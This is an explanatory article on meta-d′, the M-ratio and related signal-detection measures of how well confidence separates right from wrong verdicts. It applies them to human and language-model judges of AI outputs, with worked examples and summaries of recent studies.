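# Meta-d′ and the M-ratio as measures of how well people know when their judgements of AI outputs are right

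## Judging AI outputs and saying how sure you are

Meta-d′ (read "meta-d-prime") is a statistic from experimental psychology that measures how well a person's confidence separates their right decisions from their wrong ones. The M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, an older statistic for how good the decisions are. Maniscalco and Lau introduced meta-d′ in 2012, and psychologists have mostly used it in studies of perception and memory. People who check AI outputs face the same kind of task, because they decide whether an output is right and are more or less sure of the decision.

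Suppose a judge reviews an AI system's answers to factual questions. She gives each answer a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", then rates her confidence in that verdict from 1 (a guess) to 4 (certain). The verdict is a type 1 judgement, a decision about the answer. The rating is a type 2 judgement, a judgement about her own decision, so she can give a 4 to a verdict of "incorrect". Whoever runs the review can use the ratings to accept verdicts rated 4, have her recheck those rated 2 or 3, and send those rated 1 to a specialist. This only works if her errors are mostly among the low ratings. If they are spread evenly over the scale, the specialist sees an arbitrary sample and most of the errors are accepted.

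Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a scheme of this sort at Google DeepMind, using an AI rater's confidence rather than a person's. The AI and human raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The team sampled the AI rater 50 times per sentence and defined its confidence as the share of usable samples that gave the most common verdict. They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used human verdicts for the remaining 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Over the whole set, the combination reached 89.3% accuracy, against 87.7% for the AI alone and 80.6% for the majority vote of the human raters. The gain was modest, and it arose only because the AI was in fact less accurate on the sentences where its confidence was low. The human raters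 could express doubt only by choosing "Can't confidently assess", which the analysis scored as a mistake.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use a mathematical model to show that a person may make better decisions with advice from a less accurate AI if that AI's confidence more clearly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The same reasoning should apply to a human judge whose verdicts inform someone else's decision.

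### d′ and the criterion

Suppose the judge reviews 200 answers, of which 100 are correct. She marks 80 of the correct answers and 30 of the incorrect ones as "correct". Her hit rate, the share of correct answers that she marks "correct", is 0.80. Her false alarm rate, the share of incorrect answers that she marks "correct", is 0.30. She is right 150 times out of 200, or 75%.

Signal detection theory, the framework behind both d′ and meta-d′, pictures each answer as giving her some amount of evidence that it is correct, a point on a line. Her reading is noisy, so the correct answers scatter along the line in a bell curve and the incorrect answers scatter in another bell curve lower down. The standard version of the theory gives the two curves the same width. Her criterion is the point on the line above which she says "correct", and d′ is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations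 of the noise. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the usual formulas, where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve and *c* is the position of the criterion:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For this judge, d′ is 0.842 − (−0.524), or 1.37. Her *c* is −0.16, and zero is the midpoint between the curves, so she leans slightly towards answering "correct".

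Now suppose her employer complains that bad answers are slipping through, and she becomes stricter. She marks only 57 of the correct answers "correct", and 12 of the incorrect ones. Her accuracy drops to 72.5%. Her d′ is 1.35, practically where it was, and *c* has moved to +0.50. She sees the difference between good and bad answers as well as before and has only changed how much evidence she wants. Servajean and Servajean got a similar result with language models as the judges. In a task of sorting sentences into positive and negative, they told GPT-5 that one of the two responses carried a high risk, and its criterion moved from 0.25 to 0.93; with the risk on the other response it moved to −0.63. Its d′ showed no meaningful change. (On two other tasks GPT-5's d′ did shift somewhat with the instructions, so the separation is less clean in practice than on paper.)

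### Confidence against correctness

The type 2 judgement needs a table of its own. To keep it small, count ratings of 3 and 4 as high confidence and ratings of 1 and 2 as low. The first version of the judge, with 150 right decisions and 50 wrong ones, might produce this:

| Her decision | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 105 (type 2 hits) | 45 (type 2 misses) |
| Wrong | 20 (type 2 false alarms) | 30 (type 2 correct rejections) |

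She is highly confident in 70% of her right decisions and in 40% of her wrong ones. The rows group her decisions by whether she was right, not by whether the answers were correct, so the 150 right decisions include 70 incorrect answers that she caught. These two groupings are easy to confuse. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), participants made both kinds of judgement, rating the accuracy of language-model outputs and their own confidence in each rating. They were more confident about genuine answers than about answers with hallucinations in them. That comparison groups confidence by the type of answer, so it doesn't show whether participants were more confident when their ratings were right.

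*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) separates three properties of such ratings. Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence whether or not the decision is right. In the table, it is the overall share of high ratings, 125 out of 200. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, shown here by the gap between 70% and 40%. Metacognitive efficiency is that sensitivity relative to what the judge's d′ would allow.

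A judge with a d′ of zero cannot tell correct answers from incorrect ones, but she will still be right half the time by luck. She cannot know which half, because nothing distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. More generally, d′ limits metacognitive sensitivity, and the limit rises as d′ rises. A medical specialist and a layperson who check the same health answers will therefore differ in how well their confidence separates their right judgements from their wrong ones, even if each makes full use of what they know. Metacognitive efficiency takes this difference into account. Meta-d′ expresses sensitivity in the units of d′, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives efficiency.

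Meta-d′ and the M-ratio require a confidence rating for every decision. Fleming and Lau point out that if the judge rates her overall performance only once, at the end of the day, and the rating is too high, we can't tell whether she is unaware of her errors or merely reluctant to give herself a poor mark.

### Calibration and discrimination

When judges state their confidence as a probability, it can also be compared with how often they are right. Calibration is the agreement between the two. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) gives the standard example: someone who reports 75% confidence over many decisions should be right on 75% of them. A judge can be perfectly calibrated yet have no metacognitive sensitivity (also called discrimination), or be highly sensitive yet badly calibrated.

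Two judges each review 100 AI answers, and each is right on 80. The first says "80% sure" every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her ratings are useless for finding her 20 errors. The second says "95%" on 60 verdicts, of which 56 are right, and "85%" on the other 40, of which 24 are right. His average confidence is 91% and his accuracy is 80%, so he is overconfident by 11 points. But 16 of his 20 errors are among the 40 verdicts he rated 85%. A specialist with time to recheck only 40 of his verdicts could choose those and find 16 errors. With the first judge's verdicts, the specialist would have to choose 40 at random and would find 8 errors on average.

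A popular overall score hides this difference. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Fleming and Lau set out how it splits into parts:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which is 0.16 for both judges. C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of right decisions at that rating. R, called resolution, is the average squared gap between the share of right decisions at each rating and the judge's overall accuracy. C and R are both zero for the first judge, while for the second C is 0.0252 and R is 0.0267. Their scores are nearly identical, at 0.1600 and 0.1585.

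Real people often resemble the second judge, though less extremely. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) includes a human comparison group who answered yes/no questions and stated their chance of being right. They were right 66% of the time, and their stated chance averaged 70%. When they said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, and when they said 50%, they were right 54% of the time. They were overconfident at the top of the scale, but they were right more often when they stated higher confidence.

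Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Anyone who has the second judge's record can learn to read his "85%" as 60%. Servajean and Servajean give the extreme example of someone who says 100% on every right decision and 99% on every wrong one, and who is therefore badly calibrated but discriminates perfectly. If a judge's rating never changes, relabelling it can't help distinguish his right decisions from his wrong ones. Without the record, a rule that accepts every verdict rated above 80% would accept all 100 of the second judge's verdicts, including the errors. However, Steyvers and Peters note that apparent over- or underconfidence may be the best policy given the rewards. For example, a judge who is penalised heavily for confident mistakes has good reason to give low ratings.

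### Why the simpler measures fall short

Researchers had several ways to measure metacognitive sensitivity before meta-d′, and many still use them. The phi correlation is the ordinary correlation between accuracy (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and confidence (1 for high, 0 for low). For the judge in the table above, it is 0.27. The gamma correlation, long popular in memory research, compares every right decision with every wrong one and ignores pairs with equal confidence ratings. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which the right decision has the higher rating, minus the share in which the wrong one does. For her, it is 0.56. Type 2 d′ applies the formula for d′ to the type 2 table, z(0.70) − z(0.40), which gives 0.78.

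All three move when the judge merely becomes shyer about high ratings. The size of the problem follows from the signal detection equations. Take an ideal observer, a model judge whose confidence rests on exactly the evidence behind the decision, with a d′ of 1.37 and a criterion midway between the curves. Count a verdict as high-confidence if its evidence lies more than half a standard deviation from the criterion, which is true of 69% of verdicts. Then raise the bar to two standard deviations, which leaves 10%. The evidence and the use made of it stay the same, and the measures do this:

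| Measure | High confidence on 69% of verdicts | High confidence on 10% of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gamma | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Type 2 d′ | 0.76 | 1.03 |

Phi falls because a column with few high ratings cannot correlate strongly with a column in which three decisions out of four are right. Gamma rises because hardly any errors now get a high rating, and gamma ignores the many pairs with equal ratings. A researcher using phi would therefore conclude that the judge who gives fewer high ratings is worse at knowing when she is right, while a researcher using gamma would conclude that she is better. Phi and gamma also move in opposite directions in data from people. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded the ratings in three datasets to make participants look more or less confident. With higher confidence, phi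 rose by an average of 0.81 standard deviations and gamma fell by 0.61.

Type 2 d′ does not separate sensitivity from bias as ordinary d′ does, because it assumes that the evidence behind right decisions and the evidence behind wrong ones follow two bell curves of equal width. That assumption cannot hold. Wrong "correct" verdicts come from the part of the lower curve above the criterion, which is a cut-off tail that is densest near the criterion and thins quickly. As Fleming and Lau report, Galvin and colleagues proved in 2003 that if the curves for the answers are bell curves of equal width, the curves for right and wrong decisions are not.

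AUROC2 avoids assumptions about shape. With a four-point scale, the researcher first counts ratings of 2 and above as high confidence, then 3 and above, then 4 only. Each split gives a pair of type 2 hit and false alarm rates. The pairs trace a curve, the type 2 ROC, and AUROC2 is the area under it. Steyvers and Peters explain it as the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 being chance level. In Rahnev's recoded data, AUROC2 also rose with average confidence, by about half a standard deviation, which suggests that it is not bias-free for real ratings, although Fleming and Lau call it bias-free in theory.

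The more serious problem is that AUROC2 rises when the task gets easier. Guggenmos (2021) explains in *Measuring metacognitive performance* that this happens because hard tasks involve more pure guesses, and even an ideal observer cannot know which guesses will be right. For an ideal observer with an unbiased criterion and a fine-grained scale, AUROC2 is about 0.66 when d′ is 1 and about 0.80 when d′ is 2. Rahnev compared easy and hard conditions in three datasets and found that AUROC2 was 2.29 standard deviations higher in the easy ones, a very large effect for psychology. Phi and gamma were also higher, by 1.34 and 2.95 standard deviations.

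Servajean and Servajean tested several language models as judges. One of them, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, had a d′ of 3.24 on the sentiment task and 1.26 on a task of spotting sentences with a missing "the". Its AUROC2 fell from 0.80 to 0.57, which on its own would suggest that the model was much worse at knowing when it was right on the second task, but its M-ratio stayed at about 0.7. Part of the fall may come from the ratings, because the models used the full five-point scale only on the sentiment task, and fewer distinct ratings give a coarser curve with less area under it. The two measures can also rank judges in opposite orders. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a higher M-ratio when sorting spoken from written sentences than DeepSeek had on sentiment (0.77 against 0.69), but a lower AUROC2 (0.67 against 0.80).

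One remedy is to keep AUROC2 and match performance, so that every group or condition has the same d′. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, recommend this precaution to anyone who uses the measure. An experimenter can adjust the contrast of an image until accuracy is equal, but it is harder to adjust the difficulty of judging an AI system's answers about medicine or law. And in a study of whether a tool helps judges, a tool that works will raise their d′, and AUROC2 will rise with it even if they have become no better at knowing when they are right.

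## How meta-d′ and the M-ratio are defined and calculated

When researchers can't give every judge the same d′, they can compare how informative each judge's confidence was with how informative it could have been at that judge's d′. Maniscalco and Lau (2012) introduced meta-d′ for this purpose in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*. They extended a 2003 analysis by Galvin, Podd, Drga and Whitmore of how well an observer with a given d′ can tell their right decisions from their wrong ones. In the first application, a visual task with two possible answers, people's metacognitive sensitivity was close to, but significantly below, the ideal.

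Two years later, Fleming and Lau reviewed the available measures and recommended meta-d′ as the best measure of metacognitive sensitivity. They also proposed defining metacognitive efficiency as the M-ratio. Lau had helped devise meta-d′, so the recommendation was not independent, though it also drew on simulations by another group, Barrett, Dienes and Seth.

### How confident an ideal observer would be

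Take a new judge who reviews 400 AI outputs, of which 200 are correct and 200 are flawed. She accepts (marks as "correct") 160 of the correct outputs and 40 of the flawed ones, and rejects the rest. Her hit rate is 0.80 and her false alarm rate is 0.20, so her d′ is 1.68 and her criterion is at zero, midway between the two curves. She is right 320 times and wrong 80 times. She also rates her confidence in each verdict as high or low:

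| Output and verdict | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct output, accepted (right) | 100 | 60 |
| Flawed output, rejected (right) | 100 | 60 |
| Flawed output, accepted (wrong) | 16 | 24 |
| Correct output, rejected (wrong) | 16 | 24 |

She is highly confident in 200 of her 320 right verdicts (62.5%) and in 32 of her 80 wrong ones (40%). To compare these rates with what a d′ of 1.68 allows, we need a model of how she forms her confidence ratings.

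Maniscalco and Lau (2014) set out the full model in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. They start from the two bell curves of signal detection theory and put zero midway between them, so the evidence, *x*, is centred on +d′/2 for correct outputs and −d′/2 for flawed ones. They then add confidence criteria. The judge accepts with high confidence if *x* is above a point *k*, which is higher than the decision criterion *c*, and rejects with high confidence if *x* is below a matching point on the other side of *c*. A four-point confidence scale needs three such points on each side.

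The type 2 hit rate and false alarm rate follow directly. Write Φ(*x*) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For accepted outputs:

type 2 hit rate = [1 − Φ(k − d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c − d′/2)]

type 2 false alarm rate = [1 − Φ(k + d′/2)] / [1 − Φ(c + d′/2)]

The first line divides the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts with high confidence by the share that she accepts with any confidence. The second line gives the same ratio for flawed outputs. Rejected outputs have mirror-image formulas with their own confidence criterion.

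For the judge in the example, d′/2 is 0.84 and *c* is zero, so the denominators of the two fractions are 0.80 and 0.20. If an ideal observer has high confidence in 62.5% of right acceptances, the numerator of the first fraction is 0.625 × 0.80 = 0.50. This puts *k* at 0.84, under the peak of the upper curve. Only 4.6% of flawed outputs give evidence above that point, so the type 2 false alarm rate is 0.046/0.20 = 0.23, and by symmetry the rate for rejections is the same. An ideal observer with this judge's d′ and the same rate of high confidence when right would therefore be highly confident in about 18 of the 80 errors, compared with 32 for the judge.

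### The search for the d′ that fits

Meta-d′ quantifies this shortfall as the d′ at which 32 confident errors would be normal. Varying *k* in the two formulas while holding d′ and *c* fixed traces out a complete type 2 ROC. Each combination of d′ and *c* therefore gives one curve, and a higher d′ gives a curve with more area under it. Fleming and Lau note that, as Galvin and colleagues showed, these curves do not overlap. A single point is therefore enough to identify a judge's curve and the d′ that corresponds to it.

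The table shows the search for the judge in the example. Each row is an ideal observer with a different d′, whose confidence criteria sit wherever they must to give high confidence in 62.5% of right verdicts:

| d′ tried | Confidence criteria | Wrong verdicts with high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.49 | 62.5% (50 of 80) |
| 0.50 | ±0.57 | 51% (41 of 80) |
| 0.97 | ±0.66 | 40% (32 of 80) |
| 1.50 | ±0.79 | 27% (22 of 80) |
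| 1.68 | ±0.84 | 23% (18 of 80) |

The judge's own figure, 40%, appears in the row for 0.97, so her meta-d′ is 0.97. Her M-ratio is 0.57 (0.966 divided by 1.683, before rounding). She is right on 80% of the outputs, but her confidence separates her right verdicts from her wrong ones only as well as that of an unbiased ideal observer with a d′ of 0.97, who would be right on about 69%.

The search must also set the decision criterion, because the curve depends on that too. The choice makes no difference in the example, where *c* is zero. But suppose a strict judge has a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 1. The upper curve peaks at 1.5, so her criterion is two-thirds of the way from the midpoint to the peak. If the search tries a d′ of 1, the peak moves in to 0.5, and a criterion left at 1 would be far beyond it. The judge would then be compared with a much stricter observer. Maniscalco and Lau therefore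 hold the relative criterion, c′ = c/d′, constant. Here c′ is one-third, so the criterion is 0.33 when d′ is 1, again two-thirds of the way to the peak. They also considered a third measure of bias, the ratio of the two curves' heights at the criterion. Holding that constant would have moved the criterion out to 3.

Meta-d′ is then the d′ that an ideal observer with the same relative criterion would need in order to produce the judge's ratings.

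### Maximum likelihood

With only two confidence levels and symmetrical counts, one d′ fits the example exactly. Real data are messier. A four-point scale gives three points on the type 2 ROC for acceptances and three more for rejections, and usually no single d′ passes through them all. The usual solution is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the observed ratings are most probable. Maniscalco and Lau maximise

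log L = Σ n(y, s, r) × ln P(y | s, r)

Here *n*(*y*, *s*, *r*) is the number of times the judge gave confidence rating *y* when the output was of type *s* (correct or flawed) and her verdict was *r* (accept or reject). *P*(*y* | *s*, *r*) is the probability of that rating under the model. For an accepted correct output, for example, it is

P(y) = [Φ(k_next − m/2) − Φ(k_y − m/2)] / [1 − Φ(meta-c − m/2)]

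where *m* is the meta-d′ on trial, meta-c is *m* × c′, *k_y* is the point at which rating *y* begins and *k_next* is the point at which the next rating begins. The lowest rating begins at the decision criterion, and the highest has no upper limit. A computer adjusts *m* and the confidence criteria together until log L stops rising, while keeping the criteria in order along the line. On a four-point scale there are seven numbers to find: meta-d′ and six confidence criteria.

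These probabilities are conditional on the type of output and the verdict, so the numbers of right and wrong verdicts affect the fit only through c′, which is calculated from them. As a result, d′ can describe the verdicts and meta-d′ the ratings, although both have the same units.

In the example the sum reduces to four terms:

log L = 200 ln(h) + 120 ln(1 − h) + 32 ln(f) + 48 ln(1 − f)

where *h* is the model's type 2 hit rate and *f* its type 2 false alarm rate. With meta-d′ at 0.97, *h* and *f* match the data and log L is −265.5. If we insist on 1.68, the judge's actual d′, and let the confidence criteria move to wherever they help most, the best we can do is −269.7. The ratings are about 65 times as probable under the first value as under the second.

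Maniscalco's web page *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'* offers free Matlab code for this calculation and links to a Python translation by Alan Lee. The input is two lists of counts, one for flawed outputs and one for correct outputs, each running from the most confident "incorrect" to the most confident "correct". In the example, the lists are 100, 60, 24, 16 for flawed outputs and 16, 24, 60, 100 for correct ones. Some counts may be zero if a judge makes few errors, for instance if she never gave her top rating to a wrong verdict. Researchers commonly add a small constant such as 0.25 or 0.5 to every count so that the calculation doesn't break down, but this can bias the estimate when there are few ratings.

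### Acceptances and rejections

The confidence criteria for acceptances and rejections can differ. A judge might need less evidence to feel sure when she accepts an output than when she rejects one. Maniscalco and Lau give an example with a d′ of 2. If both confidence criteria lie one unit from the decision criterion, an ideal observer is highly confident in 59% of right verdicts and 14% of wrong ones. If the observer instead needs 1.5 units for a confident rejection and only 0.76 for a confident acceptance, she is still highly confident in 14% of wrong verdicts, but in only 54% of right ones. Confidence ratings pooled across acceptances and rejections are then less informative, even though the evidence is the same.

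Meta-d′ stays at 2 in both cases because the fit attributes the imbalance to where the judge sets her criteria. Maniscalco and Lau leave open whether this is the right treatment, and they provide code for an alternative, closer to Galvin and colleagues' approach, that counts the imbalance as a loss of sensitivity. In AI review, someone who applies the same cut-off to the ratings for acceptances and rejections does lose sensitivity, but meta-d′ does not reflect that loss.

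Researchers can also fit meta-d′ separately to each kind of verdict. This response-specific meta-d′ would be useful if, for example, a judge who rejects an output can usually point to the error, while a judge who accepts one has only failed to find any. Confidence might then be a better guide to whether rejections are right than to whether acceptances are. But two bell curves of different widths can produce the same pattern. Maniscalco and Lau simulated ratings from curves of unequal width and found that a model with equal widths and a different meta-d′ for each response fitted them well. The unequal-width model also fitted ratings simulated from the equal-width model. Unequal widths are quite plausible for AI outputs, which can be flawed in many ways, some glaring and some subtle.

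Maniscalco advises assuming equal widths unless the researcher has estimated them without using confidence ratings, for example by changing the rewards for each verdict and recording how the hit and false alarm rates change. Without such an estimate, a difference between a judge's response-specific values is hard to interpret.

### What values of the M-ratio mean

An M-ratio of 1 means that a judge's confidence ratings separate her right verdicts from her wrong ones as well as her d′ allows, which may still be poorly. For example, a judge whose d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.3 has an M-ratio of 1, but she is right on only 56% of outputs (if she is unbiased), and her confidence does little to show which verdicts are right.

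An M-ratio below 1 means that some of the evidence behind the verdicts does not reach the ratings. Fleming and Lau read a value of 0.7 as 70% efficiency, with 30% of the evidence lost. By that reading, the judge in the example loses 43%. These percentages are not literal measures of lost evidence, as one of Maniscalco and Lau's simulations shows. They gave a simulated observer a d′ of 2 and added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence after each decision and before the confidence rating. Over ten million simulated trials, meta-d′ was 1.07, so the M-ratio was 0.54. If the observer had also made the decisions from the noisier evidence, d′ would have been 1.41, which is 71% of the original. Noise harms a rating more than it would harm a verdict because the rating depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion, while the verdict depends only on which side it is on.

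In the simulation, noise in the ratings lowered meta-d′. But Maniscalco and Lau point out that quite different mechanisms could produce data that fit equally well, and they call the measure descriptive rather than explanatory.

The M-ratio can exceed 1 when the confidence rating draws on information that the verdict did not. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, lists hunches, further processing after the decision, and knowledge of other influences on performance as possible sources. Suppose the judge in the example commits to each verdict, keeps reading, and then rates her confidence. In 22 of her 32 confident errors, she notices a wrong date or a missing step and lowers her rating to low. If her ratings for right verdicts don't change, she is left with 10 confident errors out of 80, her meta-d′ rises to 2.24, and her M-ratio rises to 1.33. Her M-ratio could also exceed 1 if she knows that she is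 poor at checking legal answers and routinely gives them low ratings.

A judge who can revise her verdict after the second reading will correct some of her errors, which will raise her d′. If the verdict is locked before she rates her confidence in it, the extra information can raise only her meta-d′. Two studies of equally perceptive judges could therefore report different M-ratios just because one locked the verdicts.

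Employers also shouldn't always prefer a higher M-ratio. Maniscalco and Lau compare two observers who both have a meta-d′ of 1, the first with a d′ of 1 and the second with a d′ of 2. Their confidence is equally good at picking out errors. The first has an M-ratio of 1 and the second 0.5, but the second is right about 84% of the time and the first 69% (again assuming no bias), so anyone hiring a reviewer should choose the second. Suppose these are the same judge before and after she receives an AI tool that points out likely errors. Her decisions have improved and her confidence is as informative as before, but her M-ratio has halved. A researcher who reported only the ratio would make the tool look harmful. The lower ratio does show that she isn't using the new evidence when she rates her confidence, but it should be reported with d′ and meta-d′.

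Fleming advises choosing between sensitivity and efficiency according to the purpose. Sensitivity, measured by meta-d′ or AUROC2, is enough to establish whether a group of people has any insight into its errors. Efficiency is better for comparing groups or conditions that differ in d′.

### Differences, logarithms and low d′

Some researchers subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it, which gives −0.72 for the judge in the example. An ideal observer scores zero, and a negative value shows a loss in the same units as d′. The measure's weakness is that its range depends on d′. If meta-d′ is not below zero, a judge with a d′ of 0.5 can lose at most 0.5, while one with a d′ of 3 can lose up to 3.

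Fleming and Lau point out a different weakness of the ratio, which is that it can take extreme values when d′ is small. Suppose a judge tries to distinguish real videos from very convincing fakes. She accepts 104 of 200 real ones and 96 of 200 fakes, which gives a d′ of 0.10. If her meta-d′ is 0.30, her M-ratio is 3. If slightly better luck had changed eight of her 400 verdicts, so that she accepted 108 real videos and 92 fakes, her d′ would have been 0.20 and the same meta-d′ would have given an M-ratio of 1.5. With slightly worse luck, her d′ could have been zero, making the ratio undefined, or negative, making the ratio negative too. One such judge can dominate a group's average M-ratio.

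Taking the logarithm of the ratio helps with part of this. The ordinary average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, which suggests that a judge at half the ideal and a judge at twice the ideal are better than ideal on average. Their natural logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, average to zero, which is the logarithm of 1. Logarithms also reduce the influence of very large ratios. But if only one of d′ and meta-d′ is negative, the ratio is negative and has no logarithm, and dropping those judges would bias the sample. When d′ is close to zero, the difference (meta-d′ − d′) is safer than the ratio, though it can't make up for judges having had almost no evidence on which to base their confidence.

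### Estimating the M-ratio for a group

Most studies compare groups, for example to test whether trained reviewers have a higher M-ratio than untrained ones. The standard procedure fits the model to each person's data separately and then compares the two groups' ratios, for instance with a t-test. This gives a precise ratio the same weight as one that could have halved if eight verdicts had been different.

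Fleming's HMeta-d, a free software package, estimates everyone's M-ratio at once using a hierarchical model, which has one level for individuals and one for the group. In the model, the logarithms of the individuals' M-ratios follow a bell curve, whose mean and spread are also estimated. Each person's d′ and criterion come from the usual formulas, and the likelihood of the ratings is essentially the one given above. People with many informative ratings influence the group mean more than people with few, whose own estimates move towards the rest of the group.

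The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, which describes the values considered plausible before seeing the data. Fleming's prior for the group's mean log ratio is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. In terms of the M-ratio, this puts 95% of the probability between about 0.14 and 7.1. He chose it to cover 167 estimates from his laboratory's earlier studies of perception, and users can change it. The method then produces a range of probable values for the group's M-ratio. To compare two groups, a researcher checks whether the 95% interval for the difference between them excludes zero. The method can handle empty cells, so researchers don't need to add constants to the counts.

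As a demonstration, Fleming reanalysed an experiment in which people judged which of two patches contained more dots. Seven participants had damage to the front of the prefrontal cortex and 19 were healthy. The patients' M-ratio was lower, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. The estimate for the patients was also less certain than for the healthy group, as expected with only seven people.

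Fleming then tested HMeta-d on simulated groups of 20 people whose true M-ratio he had set, with between 20 and 400 decisions each. At moderate values of d′, all the methods did about equally well. When d′ was low and people made fewer than about 100 decisions, the standard fits tended to put the M-ratio too low, which could lead a researcher to conclude that ideal observers had poor metacognition. With around 20 decisions per person and a high d′, every method gave values that were too high. The standard methods gave too many false positives with fewer than about 200 decisions per person, whereas HMeta-d controlled the false positive rate down to about 50. This is encouraging for AI review, where carefully checking one long answer can take many minutes and few people will do 200. However, Fleming generated the simulated ratings from the meta-d′ model, so the tests show that HMeta-d can recover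 the true M-ratio when that model holds, but not how it behaves when people depart from it.

Running a t-test on the individual estimates from this software is an easy mistake to make. The test treats the estimates as independent, but they have already influenced one another.

### Tasks with two possible answers

Fleming's main requirement is that the task have two classes of item and two possible responses, with a confidence rating for each response. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how easy it is to miss this requirement. Cacioli collected 224,000 answers by having four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer 8,000 factual questions at seven temperature settings, which control how random a model's choice of words is. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of an answer, which is high when the model gave each successive piece of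 the answer a high probability. The original version of the paper reported M-ratios for the four models from 0.85 to 1.05 on one of the two question sets. Its most striking finding was that Mistral had the highest d′ but the lowest M-ratio.

In July 2026 Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios in a revised version, arguing that open-ended question answering has no type 1 decision of the kind meta-d′ requires. A model that answers "the Danube" to a question about rivers has chosen from an unlimited number of possible answers rather than sorted something into two classes. The researcher labels the answer "correct" or "incorrect" afterwards.

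The original version calculated d′ by treating correct and incorrect answers as the two classes and the log-probability as the evidence. It divided the log-probabilities into eight bins, counted the upper four as one response and the lower four as the other, and used distance from the middle as confidence. Both d′ and meta-d′ therefore came from the log-probability. Because there was no separate confidence rating, no information could be lost between the decision and the rating, and the ratio was bound to be near 1 regardless of the model's metacognitive ability. The confidence interval included 1 for three of the four models. Mistral's ratio was lower, at 0.85, but Mistral also had the most unequal bell curves of the models for which Cacioli had measured them, and that alone could move the ratio away from 1.

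The revised version replaces the M-ratio with a measure from information theory that needs no two-way decision. It also corrects the answer key. The original scoring had marked many correct answers as wrong, and it penalised the most long-winded model most heavily. An intermediate version had reported that more accurate models tended to have less informative confidence, but this pattern largely disappeared with better labels. A hand check of further answers found that 18.4% of those the corrected scorer still rejected were correct. Errors in the answer key can also distort studies of human judges. If the key is wrong about an output, a judge who is correct and confident counts as confidently wrong, which lowers both d′ and meta-d′ and changes the M-ratio unpredictably.

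A judge who calls an AI output "correct" or "incorrect" supplies the decision that Cacioli's models lacked. The outputs belong to two classes, correct and flawed, before she sees them, and she gives one of two responses. The four combinations of class and response are the four rows of the table for the 400 outputs. Her confidence rating is a separate response, which may use more or less of the evidence than the verdict did, so the ratio is informative. The same is true for "real or AI-generated?", for choosing the better of two answers, where the classes are "the better answer came first" and "the better answer came second", and for language models that act as judges. Servajean and Servajean had models sort sentences into two classes and then rate their confidence, so Cacioli's objection doesn't apply to their M-ratios.

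Many ways of reviewing AI outputs don't produce the data needed to calculate meta-d′. A reviewer who has to find the faulty line in a program chooses among hundreds of lines. The raters in Jain and colleagues' study had a third option, "Can't confidently assess", so a researcher who wanted meta-d′ from such data would have to leave out those responses or also ask for a forced choice. Some studies ask for a single rating, say from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). Treating the side of the midpoint as the verdict and the distance from it as the confidence repeats the original design of Cacioli's paper, and the M-ratio will again be close to 1 for reasons unrelated to the judge. For tasks with more than two answers, Fleming suggests AUROC2, if there is a separate confidence rating.

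Even when the verdict is two-way, the model's other assumptions may not hold. The model has fixed confidence criteria, but Fleming cites evidence that people adjust theirs from one decision to the next. Fleming and Lau note that these shifts lower the M-ratio, just as noise in the evidence does. They also assume that all the items are about equally difficult, so that differences in confidence come from noise inside the judge. Experimenters can keep difficulty about equal when the items are dots or stripes on a screen, but a typical batch of AI answers includes both errors that anyone would spot and errors that an expert would miss.

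## Tests of the measure in simulations and large datasets

Few real judges will meet all the assumptions of the meta-d′ model, so it matters how inaccurate the scores become when the assumptions fail. The first analyses covered only the ideal observer, for whom meta-d′ equals d′ by definition. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) extended the analysis to observers who base their confidence on worse or better evidence than their decisions.

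Barrett and colleagues simulated observers who had to detect a stimulus, much as a judge looks for a flaw in an AI output. In one model, the evidence decayed and gained noise between the decision and the confidence rating. In another, the observer kept gathering evidence after the decision. They then varied the decision and confidence criteria, stopping only where hit or false alarm rates became extreme. In the main examples, where d′ was 1, meta-d′ stayed below 1 in the first model and above 1 in the second, and it changed little as the criteria moved. Type 2 d′ was less stable, even on an easier test. For an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, it could be 0.40 or 0.95 depending only on the criteria.

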